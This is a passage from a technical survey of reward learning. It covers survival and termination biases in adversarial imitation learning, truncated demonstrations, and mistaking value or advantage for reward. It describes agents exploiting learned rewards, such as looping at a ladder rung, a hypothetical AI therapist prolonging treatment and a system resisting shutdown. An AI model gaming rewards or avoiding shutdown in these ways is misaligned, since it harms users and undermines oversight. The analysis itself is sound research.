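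Kostrikov and colleagues report that calculating the return of the final step directly was much less stable in practice than learning the value of the absorbing state by repeated updates. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the direct calculation divides the absorbing state's reward by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1 in the classifier's reward for the absorbing state changes the return of the final step by 9.9 at once. With repeated updates, the first update changes the value of the absorbing state by only 0.1, and the rest follows gradually. A classifier's output fluctuates throughout training, and repeated updates smooth out fluctuations that the direct calculation passes on in full.

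Arnob (2020) uses the same formula in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but gives the opposite reason, that it makes the implementation more stable. The two algorithms use different classifiers and reinforcement learning methods, so both reports may be accurate, and a programmer would have to try both versions.

### Rewards of either sign

A simpler correction leaves the environment unchanged and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which Jena and colleagues call a neutral reward function. The reward is 0 when D = 0.5, about +2.2 when D = 0.9 and about −2.2 when D = 0.1.

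Their argument for it assumes a perfect classifier that gives +R for each expert action and −R for any other. An agent that loops just before the goal alternates between −R and +R, starting with −R, so looping never increases its return. An agent that ends the episode early with a wrong action receives −R for its last step, whereas the expert receives +R for finishing the task. In both cases the expert's path is better for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

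The argument does not cover the start of training. A new learner does almost nothing right, so D might be 0.1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, an episode of 100 such steps has a return of about −139, compared with −2.2 for an episode that ends after one step, so the agent's best immediate option is to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues raise this objection to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2017 method that uses the same formula with a zero reward after the end. They report that agents commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

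#### Tasks with several endings

Jena and colleagues compared these corrections on five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three tasks can end in more than one way. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. The learners had 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table shows the share of successful episodes, and the rows with D fixed at 0.5 used no expert data.

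| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −log(1 − D), D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

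The positive formula failed on every task, and its episodes always ran until the time limit, which is strong evidence of survival bias. The evidence that the neutral formula beats the negative one is weaker. Each figure comes from 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.93 on GoToDoor amounts to about two episodes. The neutral formula also did better on the other two tasks with several endings, by larger margins.

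DAC's score of 0.26 on GoToDoor is close to the 0.25 that an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues explain that DAC has only one absorbing state for all endings, so success and failure lead to the same reward afterwards. If that reward is 0.69 per step and γ = 0.99, reaching any ending is worth about 69, while choosing the right door changes the reward of only a single step. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might solve this problem, but the experiment did not test that.

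Jena and colleagues mention two further drawbacks of DAC. It requires changes to the environment, which may be impossible if the programmer can only send actions to a finished simulator or a real machine. It also learned more slowly in their tests, perhaps because the classifier has one more reward to learn. However, they used their own version of DAC, which learns only from the current policy's experience, whereas the original also reuses older experience. This change may explain some of the difference in speed or success.

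#### Robots that can fall

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight reward formulas on simulated robots and found almost the reverse ranking. The table shows GAIL's scores with five demonstrations for the three common formulas, scaled so that the expert's score is 1.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
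| Hopper | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.966 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.101 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
| Reacher | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.912 |

Here the neutral formula did no better than the negative one on three of the four robots whose episodes can end in a fall. This is expected from the objection about early training, because an untrained robot can fall within a few steps but needs long training to walk like the expert. In the grid tasks, a complete success takes only about ten steps, so a learner may reach one before it learns to end episodes early. The neutral formula therefore removes the bias of a trained classifier but not the bias at the start of training.

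Wang concludes that the success of the positive formula conflicts with the findings about DAC. The conflict seems smaller than Wang suggests, because Kostrikov and colleagues themselves note that the positive formula works well when the agent should survive, and none of Wang's six tasks requires the agent to end the episode quickly.

Making the reward positive was not enough either. The formula exp(D), which lies between 1 and about 2.7, scored −0.008 on Ant and 0.243 on Walker2d, while D itself, which lies between 0 and 1, scored above 1 on both. Wang suspects that exp(D) hinders early learning because it gives a reward of at least 1 even to a step quite unlike the expert's.

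### Correcting values that the algorithm learns directly

IQ-Learn learns action values directly and computes the reward from them, without a separate classifier. When a step leads into a terminal state, it sets that state's value to zero. *LS-IQ* shows how this causes both survival and termination bias, and it changes the calculation to correct them.

The paper proves that one common version of IQ-Learn amounts to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, a positive one for steps in the expert's record and a negative one for steps in the learner's. Suppose these rewards are +2 and −2, as in one of the paper's experiments, and γ = 0.99. A learner that never imitates the expert receives −2 at every step, so continuing forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200. If it falls over, IQ-Learn values that last step at only −2, so falling looks far better than continuing. The same error makes success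 look worse than continuing, because the step on which the expert reaches the goal and ends the episode is worth only +2, while endless expert-like steps would be worth +200.

*LS-IQ* sets the value of the absorbing state to +200 when the expert enters it and −200 when the learner does. The learner's fall is then worth −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200, the same as continuing forever with a reward of −2 at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues found this closed form unstable, but in *LS-IQ* the user fixes the reward after termination in advance, so it cannot fluctuate with a classifier.

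In a small test of this change, the agent was a point that had to reach an area in the middle of a map without entering another area that ended the episode. The expert never entered the second area. The agent reached the middle reliably with the corrected calculation but not with IQ-Learn's.

In a test on a simulated humanoid, the learned value of a fall went to about −200 with the correction, and the robot learned to walk. Without the correction, the value of a fall stayed between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. In the failed runs, the average value of ordinary steps was close to or below that of a fall, as one would expect if the robot had little reason to stay up. Both versions limited all values to the range from −200 to 200. With neither the correction nor the limit, the values grew enormously, although some runs still did fairly well.

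The value assigned to the ending depends on whether the expert or the learner reached it, not on what the ending is like, which is a problem for anyone interested in the reward. If the learner reaches the goal exactly as often as the expert, the targets of +200 and −200 have equal weight in setting that value. This can produce good imitation, but the value doesn't measure how much the demonstrator wanted to reach the goal.

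### Episodes of fixed length

A researcher can also make every episode last the same number of steps, T. Adding a constant c to every reward then adds the same total to every episode, so it gives the agent no reason to linger or hurry. The HalfCheetah and Reacher tasks in Wang's experiment have fixed lengths, since neither robot can end an episode early. All eight formulas scored between 1.085 and 1.107 on HalfCheetah and between 0.887 and 0.924 on Reacher. These tasks differ from the others in other ways too, but the contrast with Hopper and Ant is hard to explain without the difference in endings.

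The reward has to continue for all T steps. If a program pads a short episode with steps whose reward is always zero, the totals don't change and the bias remains. The simulator also has to define what happens after the episode would have ended. A fallen robot might lie on the floor until time runs out, and a person who has left the room would spend the remaining steps outside. Training requires records of those steps from both the expert and the learner, which can be expensive to collect, and keeping a real machine running after a failure may be unsafe.

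A fixed length also leaves the constant itself unknown, as in the example of the concert, where the choices determined only w − u.

Methods that learn action values directly have another difficulty when demonstrations stop at a fixed time. *LS-IQ* notes that if a walking robot's demonstration never reaches an absorbing state, nothing fixes the overall level of the values. Each value depends on the next one, and the last recorded step has no successor. If the value after that step is 10 too high, the value at that step can be 9.9 too high and the equations still hold. To fix this, the paper sets the value of every expert step to the maximum, which is 200 in the example above. This worked well in its experiments, but the paper acknowledges that it changes the original problem and adds a bias towards the expert's data.

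### Failures that do not end the episode

An agent can make its goal unreachable without ending the episode. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off the table can keep moving but can no longer put the object in the right place. In *TW-CRL*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) define a trap state as a non-goal state from which every action leads to another trap state. Trap states therefore form a kind of absorbing region, but the simulator need not mark them as terminal or penalize them.

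Expert demonstrations contain little evidence about traps because experts avoid them. TW-CRL therefore starts with successful demonstrations and adds the learner's own failures as they occur. It trains a reward network to give each state in a successful run a value of +w(t) and each state in a failed run a value of −w(t), where

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))^t, with f(t) = (exp(αt) − 1)/(exp(αT) − 1)

T is the length of the run, and the user chooses α. The weight is 0 at the start of a run and 1 at the end. With T = 100 and α = 0.1, it is about 0.29 halfway through and above 0.99 at step 75. Late states therefore receive most of the credit or blame, and early states, which successes and failures often share, receive little. An agent that reaches the goal stays there until time runs out, so it collects the goal's reward for longer if it arrives sooner.

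Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with GAIL, AIRL, maximum entropy IRL and three other methods. In a maze with traps and 35 successful demonstrations, TW-CRL averaged a return of 253, compared with 160 for AIRL, 159 for GAIL and 130 for maximum entropy IRL. In a harder maze, TW-CRL averaged 201, AIRL 49, GAIL 114 and maximum entropy IRL 78. Maps of the rewards learned in the first maze show that GAIL, AIRL and maximum entropy IRL gave high rewards only to places on the demonstrated routes and did not single out the traps. TW-CRL marked the traps as bad and found a shortcut that no demonstration contained.

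Unlike most of the experiments above, this comparison includes a likelihood method, but it does not isolate the effect of how endings are treated, because TW-CRL also uses information about which runs succeeded. GAIL, AIRL and maximum entropy IRL do not use this information. On a simple reaching task with a robot arm, where there is less to learn from failure, maximum entropy IRL did as well as TW-CRL (−5.97 against −5.98).

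The labels can also be wrong, because Li and colleagues treat the last state of a failed run as a trap, while acknowledging that it may not be one. If an agent is one step from the goal when time runs out, its position receives a value of −1, the same as a real trap. Successful runs that pass through the same position can offset this error, but a single failed run is not enough to determine whether the agent was stuck or only needed more time.

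## When the record ends before the agent's purpose

Truncation is hard to spot in a file of demonstrations because the entries stop in the same way whether the record was cut short or the episode ended. The programmer has to find out which happened.

A program that treats a truncated record as complete follows the usual convention and sets the future value of the last recorded state to zero. But people often go somewhere only because of what they can do next. The program then has to account for the trip by assigning a reward to the place itself, when the place's value came from what the person could do afterwards.

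### A journey recorded as far as the station

Suppose a person at home can stay there, for a reward of 0, or go to the station. Each step at the station, including the first, gives a reward s. From the station, the person can wait or take a train to the seaside. Taking the train gives a reward b and ends the episode, after which the value is 0. Values are soft, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. In the full record, the person leaves home in 8 of 10 choices and takes the train in 9 of 10 choices at the station.

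The rewards follow by working backwards. Staying at home has a log-probability of log 0.2 = 0.9V(home) − V(home), so V(home) is 16.09, and going to the station must be worth 16.09 + log 0.8 = 15.87. Waiting at the station is worth the same, because it also earns s and leads to the station:

s + 0.9V(station) = 15.87

The person chooses to wait one time in ten, so V(station) = 15.87 − log 0.1 = 18.17. This gives s = −0.49 and b = 18.07, which means the person slightly dislikes the station and wants to get to the seaside.

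Now suppose the recording always stops when the person arrives at the station, and the program marks the station as terminal. V(station) is then zero, and the same equation gives s = 15.87.

| | Full record | Record cut at the station, station treated as terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step at the station | −0.49 | 15.87 |
| Reward for reaching the seaside | 18.07 | no evidence |
| Predicted probability of leaving home | 0.80 | 0.80 |

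The second fit attributes the whole value of the journey that follows to the station. This mistake isn't visible in the data, because both fits predict the choices at home perfectly. It shows when someone trains an agent on the second reward and lets it wait at the station. Waiting forever would earn the agent 158.7, so it would never take the train, even if the designer added the correct reward of 18.07 for reaching the seaside. By the person's own rewards, going to the station and waiting there forever is worth −4.9 from home, while going to the seaside without delay is worth 15.8.

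A program can avoid this error, even with a cut record, by leaving out the missing choices but still modeling the station as a place where the person goes on choosing. The choices at home then determine only that s + 0.9V(station) = 15.87, which leaves the analyst uncertain about the rewards instead of confident in the wrong ones. The true rewards satisfy this equation, but so do s = 1.59 and b = 0, which describe someone who enjoys the station and doesn't care about the seaside.

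The simpler gradient, which compares recorded and expected feature totals, needs a further correction. The cut record contains no arrivals at the seaside, while the expected totals include some, so the gradient would lower b as if the person were avoiding the place. To prevent this, the program has to add to the recorded totals the feature totals expected under the current policy from the last recorded state onwards.

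### How much confusion does harm

The agent never leaves the station because the program took all of the station's value for reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that a much smaller error can have the same effect. Van Roy teaches their analysis in *Reward Learning* (2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. The relative value V*(s) of a state is the total amount by which an optimal agent starting there can expect to exceed that long-run average. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to the degree κ if, apart from a shift and a change of scale,

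r̂(s) = (1 − κ) r(s) + κV*(s)

where κ is above 0 and at most 1. Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1 and the terminal goal a large reward M. (A terminal goal is something wanted for its own sake. It does not end the episode here.) An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at the instrumental goal. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which always sends it back to the common state.

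Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends on average 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so its average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12. If the common state's relative value is 0, the instrumental goal's is 16.8 and the terminal goal's is 18.9. With κ = 0.13, the learned reward for the instrumental goal is therefore about 1.31 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31 per step, while the full cycle averages 1.25. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

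The threshold in this case is about 12.6 per cent. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it falls to about 0.2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst result once M is large enough and ε small enough. In their proof, M > 9/κ² and ε < κ/3 are sufficient.

Van Roy's notes explain this sensitivity with a picture. Each policy corresponds to a point in a triangle, determined by the share of time the agent spends in each state. Because the agent can rarely be at the terminal goal, the possible points form a very flat region. A slight change in the direction of the reward can then move the best point from one corner of the region to another.

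Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive in this way:

- some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often;
- some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The journey to the seaside meets both, since the trip ends at the seaside but the agent can wait at the station for any length of time. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

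Their practical example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. It could return to the rung any number of times, but completing the level would have ended the game. The explanation fits the behaviour well, though nobody tested it by varying the degree of conflation.

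Two further cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for one minute, which is an early step in treatment. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the first step forever. In the other case, a user wants a system to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The system then has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps. The usual worry about shutdown is different: staying on helps the system achieve some other goal.

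### Choosing between clips

Marklund and colleagues trace the confusion to a common way of learning rewards from comparisons. A person sees two short clips of behaviour, called trajectory segments, and says which is better. The program then assumes that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

1 / (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

where the return of a clip is the total reward within it, called the partial return. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017. Fitting the reward is again a maximum likelihood problem.

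Every clip is a truncated record, and the program counts nothing after the last frame, but the person watching may well think about what comes next. Suppose one clip shows the traveller going to the station and another shows the traveller staying at home for a step. If the traveller judges each clip by its reward plus the discounted value of the state where it ends, they prefer the first clip 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as when they choose for themselves. Fitting the partial-return model to these preferences gives a step at the station a reward 1.39 higher than a step at home, when its true reward is 0.49 lower.

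When the reward depends only on the state, a learner can mistake value for reward completely. Marklund and colleagues consider unlimited comparisons between single-move clips that begin in the same state, made by people who take future value into account. The starting state contributes equally to both clips, so the preference depends only on the values of the two destinations. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.08. Marklund and colleagues add that longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value that is also severely misaligned, but their theorem does not cover that case.

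### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Others describe people's judgments differently and reach a less alarming conclusion. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much return its actions give up compared with the best available ones. The advantage of an action is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

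where Q* and V* are optimal values. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, and the regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. In one of their examples, every step towards or away from a goal costs 1. Two clips of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one heads for the goal and has no regret, while the other heads away from it and has a regret of 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will be indifferent. In a study with human judges in a grid world, regret predicted preferences better than partial return did.

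*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if people judge clips by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums over the clips explain people's preferences. These numbers are advantages, but the program uses them as rewards.

Using exact advantages as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because no plan can earn more than zero in total, and a plan earns zero only if it always takes a best action. This is potential shaping with Φ = V*. If the value is the reward instead, an agent that waits at the station collects the station's value again at every step. The advantage of waiting subtracts the value that the agent already had there. A reward that depends only on the state cannot do this, which is one reason the two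 papers reach such different conclusions.

The table gives the advantages for the journey to the seaside, using optimal values and the rewards from the full record.

| Action | True reward | Advantage | Advantage plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −1.58 | 0.42 |
| Go to the station | −0.49 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait at the station | −0.49 | −2.29 | −0.29 |
| Take the train | 18.07 | 0 | 2 |

#### The constant that equal clips hide

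The last column matters because it has the same likelihood as the column before it. If all clips have n steps, adding a constant c to the number for every step adds nc to the totals of both clips in every comparison, so the differences and the likelihood stay the same. But a trained agent's episodes can vary in length. With c = 2, going to the seaside earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while staying at home forever earns 4.2, so the agent never leaves.

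Knox and colleagues' remedy is to extend a clip past the end of the episode by adding zero-reward steps from an absorbing state to itself. If a three-step clip reaches a terminal state after one step, the constant now adds c to its total, compared with 3c for a clip that does not end, so comparing the two provides evidence about c. Zero is a safer assumption here than in the earlier examples because an absorbing state offers only one action, and the advantage of that action is exactly zero, however pleasant or unpleasant the state is.

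They tested this in 30 randomly generated grid worlds, using three-step clips and simulated judges who chose by regret. Including the extra steps greatly improved the agents trained on the mistaken reward. It also moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage hardly changed, since adding the same constant to every action's advantage does not change which action has the highest.

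The remaining error can still push an agent towards or away from ending an episode. Knox and colleagues consider loops, which are sequences of steps that return to their starting state. Without discounting, an agent will never end the episode if it can repeat a loop with positive total reward, and will always end it if every loop has negative total reward. Either bias is harmless if the best policy also behaves that way.

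From this they predicted when training on the mistaken reward would do at least as well as acting directly on the advantages. The prediction was highly accurate for differences in performance over 1,080 runs. However, they do not know what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative, so a designer cannot count on the bias suiting the task.

Agents in 100 test worlds learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one, because the mistaken reward already contains information about the future. Acting directly on the learned advantages worked better still and required no further training.

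#### Conversations with language models

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the fine-tuning of language models, including the early versions of ChatGPT. People compared single responses, and the developers used the comparisons to fit a function that they called a reward. They then trained the model to maximise this function for each response separately, which amounts to setting γ to zero. This is odd if the function is a reward, because rewards should add up over all the turns of a conversation. Comparisons of single responses also cannot determine γ, since each response is a single step with no later rewards to discount.

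If the people instead judged by regret, the oddity disappears. The fitted function is then an advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account, so it is correct to maximise it one response at a time. Only the interpretation of the algorithm changes. For example, a judge may prefer a response that asks the user to clarify a vague request, because it will lead to a better answer later. A program that treated such scores, with a positive constant included, as rewards to add up over a whole conversation could learn to keep asking questions.

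The paper does not test this reinterpretation on language models. The reinterpretation also assumes that the judges can tell how a conversation would continue under the best possible responses, which seems doubtful for long or technical tasks.

### Adding the value of the last state

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object to the regret model because it relies on people having correct beliefs. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. This person may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A program that knows how the grid works and assumes the person does too will infer that something valuable is on the left.

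Their alternative is to score a clip by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

where s_T is the last state and V is the value that the person expects from there on. The program learns both r and V from the comparisons, and V does not have to be correct. In the example, the false belief about the left edge goes into V, while r still says that the person wants the treasure.

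Comparing clips that end in the same state can separate the two. Suppose the traveller goes to the station and waits there for a step in one clip, and stays at home for a step before going to the station in another. Both clips end at the station, so V cancels. The first has a total reward of −0.97 and the second −0.49, so with β = 1 the traveller prefers the second 62 per cent of the time. This preference shows that the traveller likes a step at the station less than a step at home, which the record cut at the station could not show.

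The theoretical guarantee rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following it. Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some pair of r and V explains all the person's preferences between clips, and that the r in any such pair represents the person's preferences over endless futures.

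The second axiom includes the restriction that, in the future the person imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on where the clip ends. A task that can end permanently in either success or failure violates this restriction. The paper shows that adding fictitious states to the model can repair some violations. The theorem also does not determine the constant in the reward, so the bias returns if a program later sets the after-end reward to zero.

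Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was slower when the differences in value were larger and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

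That is a lot of comparisons for 25 states, and the simulated people followed exactly the model the program assumed. If people choose by partial return, the method still works, because V can be zero everywhere. If they choose by regret and have false beliefs, the paper shows none of the three models recovers the right reward.

The method also needs information that IRL usually lacks. People who compare clips can see outcomes and say whether they like them, whereas a demonstration shows only what someone chose to do. Adding an unknown V to a truncated demonstration therefore prevents a false conclusion but often leaves the reward undetermined, as it did in the station example.

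### Inferring a reward from a single state

The shortest possible record contains a single moment. Shah and colleagues consider a robot that enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. The robot sees how the room looks now but none of Alice's actions. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, Alice has probably been taking care not to break it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, uses the soft choice model of maximum causal entropy IRL. For a candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state:

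p(observed state | θ) = Σ p(past and observed state | θ)

Suppose the robot finds the traveller at the station and knows that they were at home two steps earlier. The traveller either went to the station at once and waited there, or stayed at home for a step and then went. If a candidate reward gives these pasts probabilities of 0.18 and 0.35, the observed state has a likelihood of 0.53. The algorithm calculates the usual IRL gradient for each past and averages the gradients, weighting each by its past's share of that likelihood (0.34 and 0.66). In practice, it carries the sums forward one step at a time instead of listing every past.

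Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left something out. The robot learned not to break a vase or a toy train, and to collect apples after seeing two in a basket. It broke a vase that lay far from Alice's route, because Alice would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it learned to avoid the vase. All these tests assume that the robot knows how the environment works and which features might matter.

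The algorithm also needs an assumed value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. If an indifferent person had a 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase at each step, it would survive 10 steps with a probability of 0.35 but 50 steps with a probability of only 0.005. A longer past is therefore stronger evidence that Alice cares about the vase. But it is weaker evidence that she wants apples, since someone who has collected only two in 100 steps can't want them very much. In the experiments, too small a T left the estimate of what Alice wanted uncertain. Too large a T still gave good results for things to avoid but worse ones for tasks to perform.

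T is also Alice's planning horizon. The algorithm sets all value after the observed moment to zero, which treats her plan as ending when the robot arrives. Shah and colleagues note that the inferred reward is therefore likely to be highest for the state the robot found. That inference is reasonable for a tidy room, but a robot that finds a half-packed suitcase could conclude that its owner wants it half packed. In the apple task, the algorithm also gave a small positive reward to carrying an apple, although Alice carried apples only to get them into the basket.

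Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people make long plans and that seeing only part of one could lead to bad inferences. They did not know how serious this problem is outside their grid worlds. A natural extension would let Alice's plan continue past the robot's arrival and treat the remaining time as another unknown. The robot could then consider that Alice might still be filling the suitcase, but it would have even less evidence about which plan she was following.
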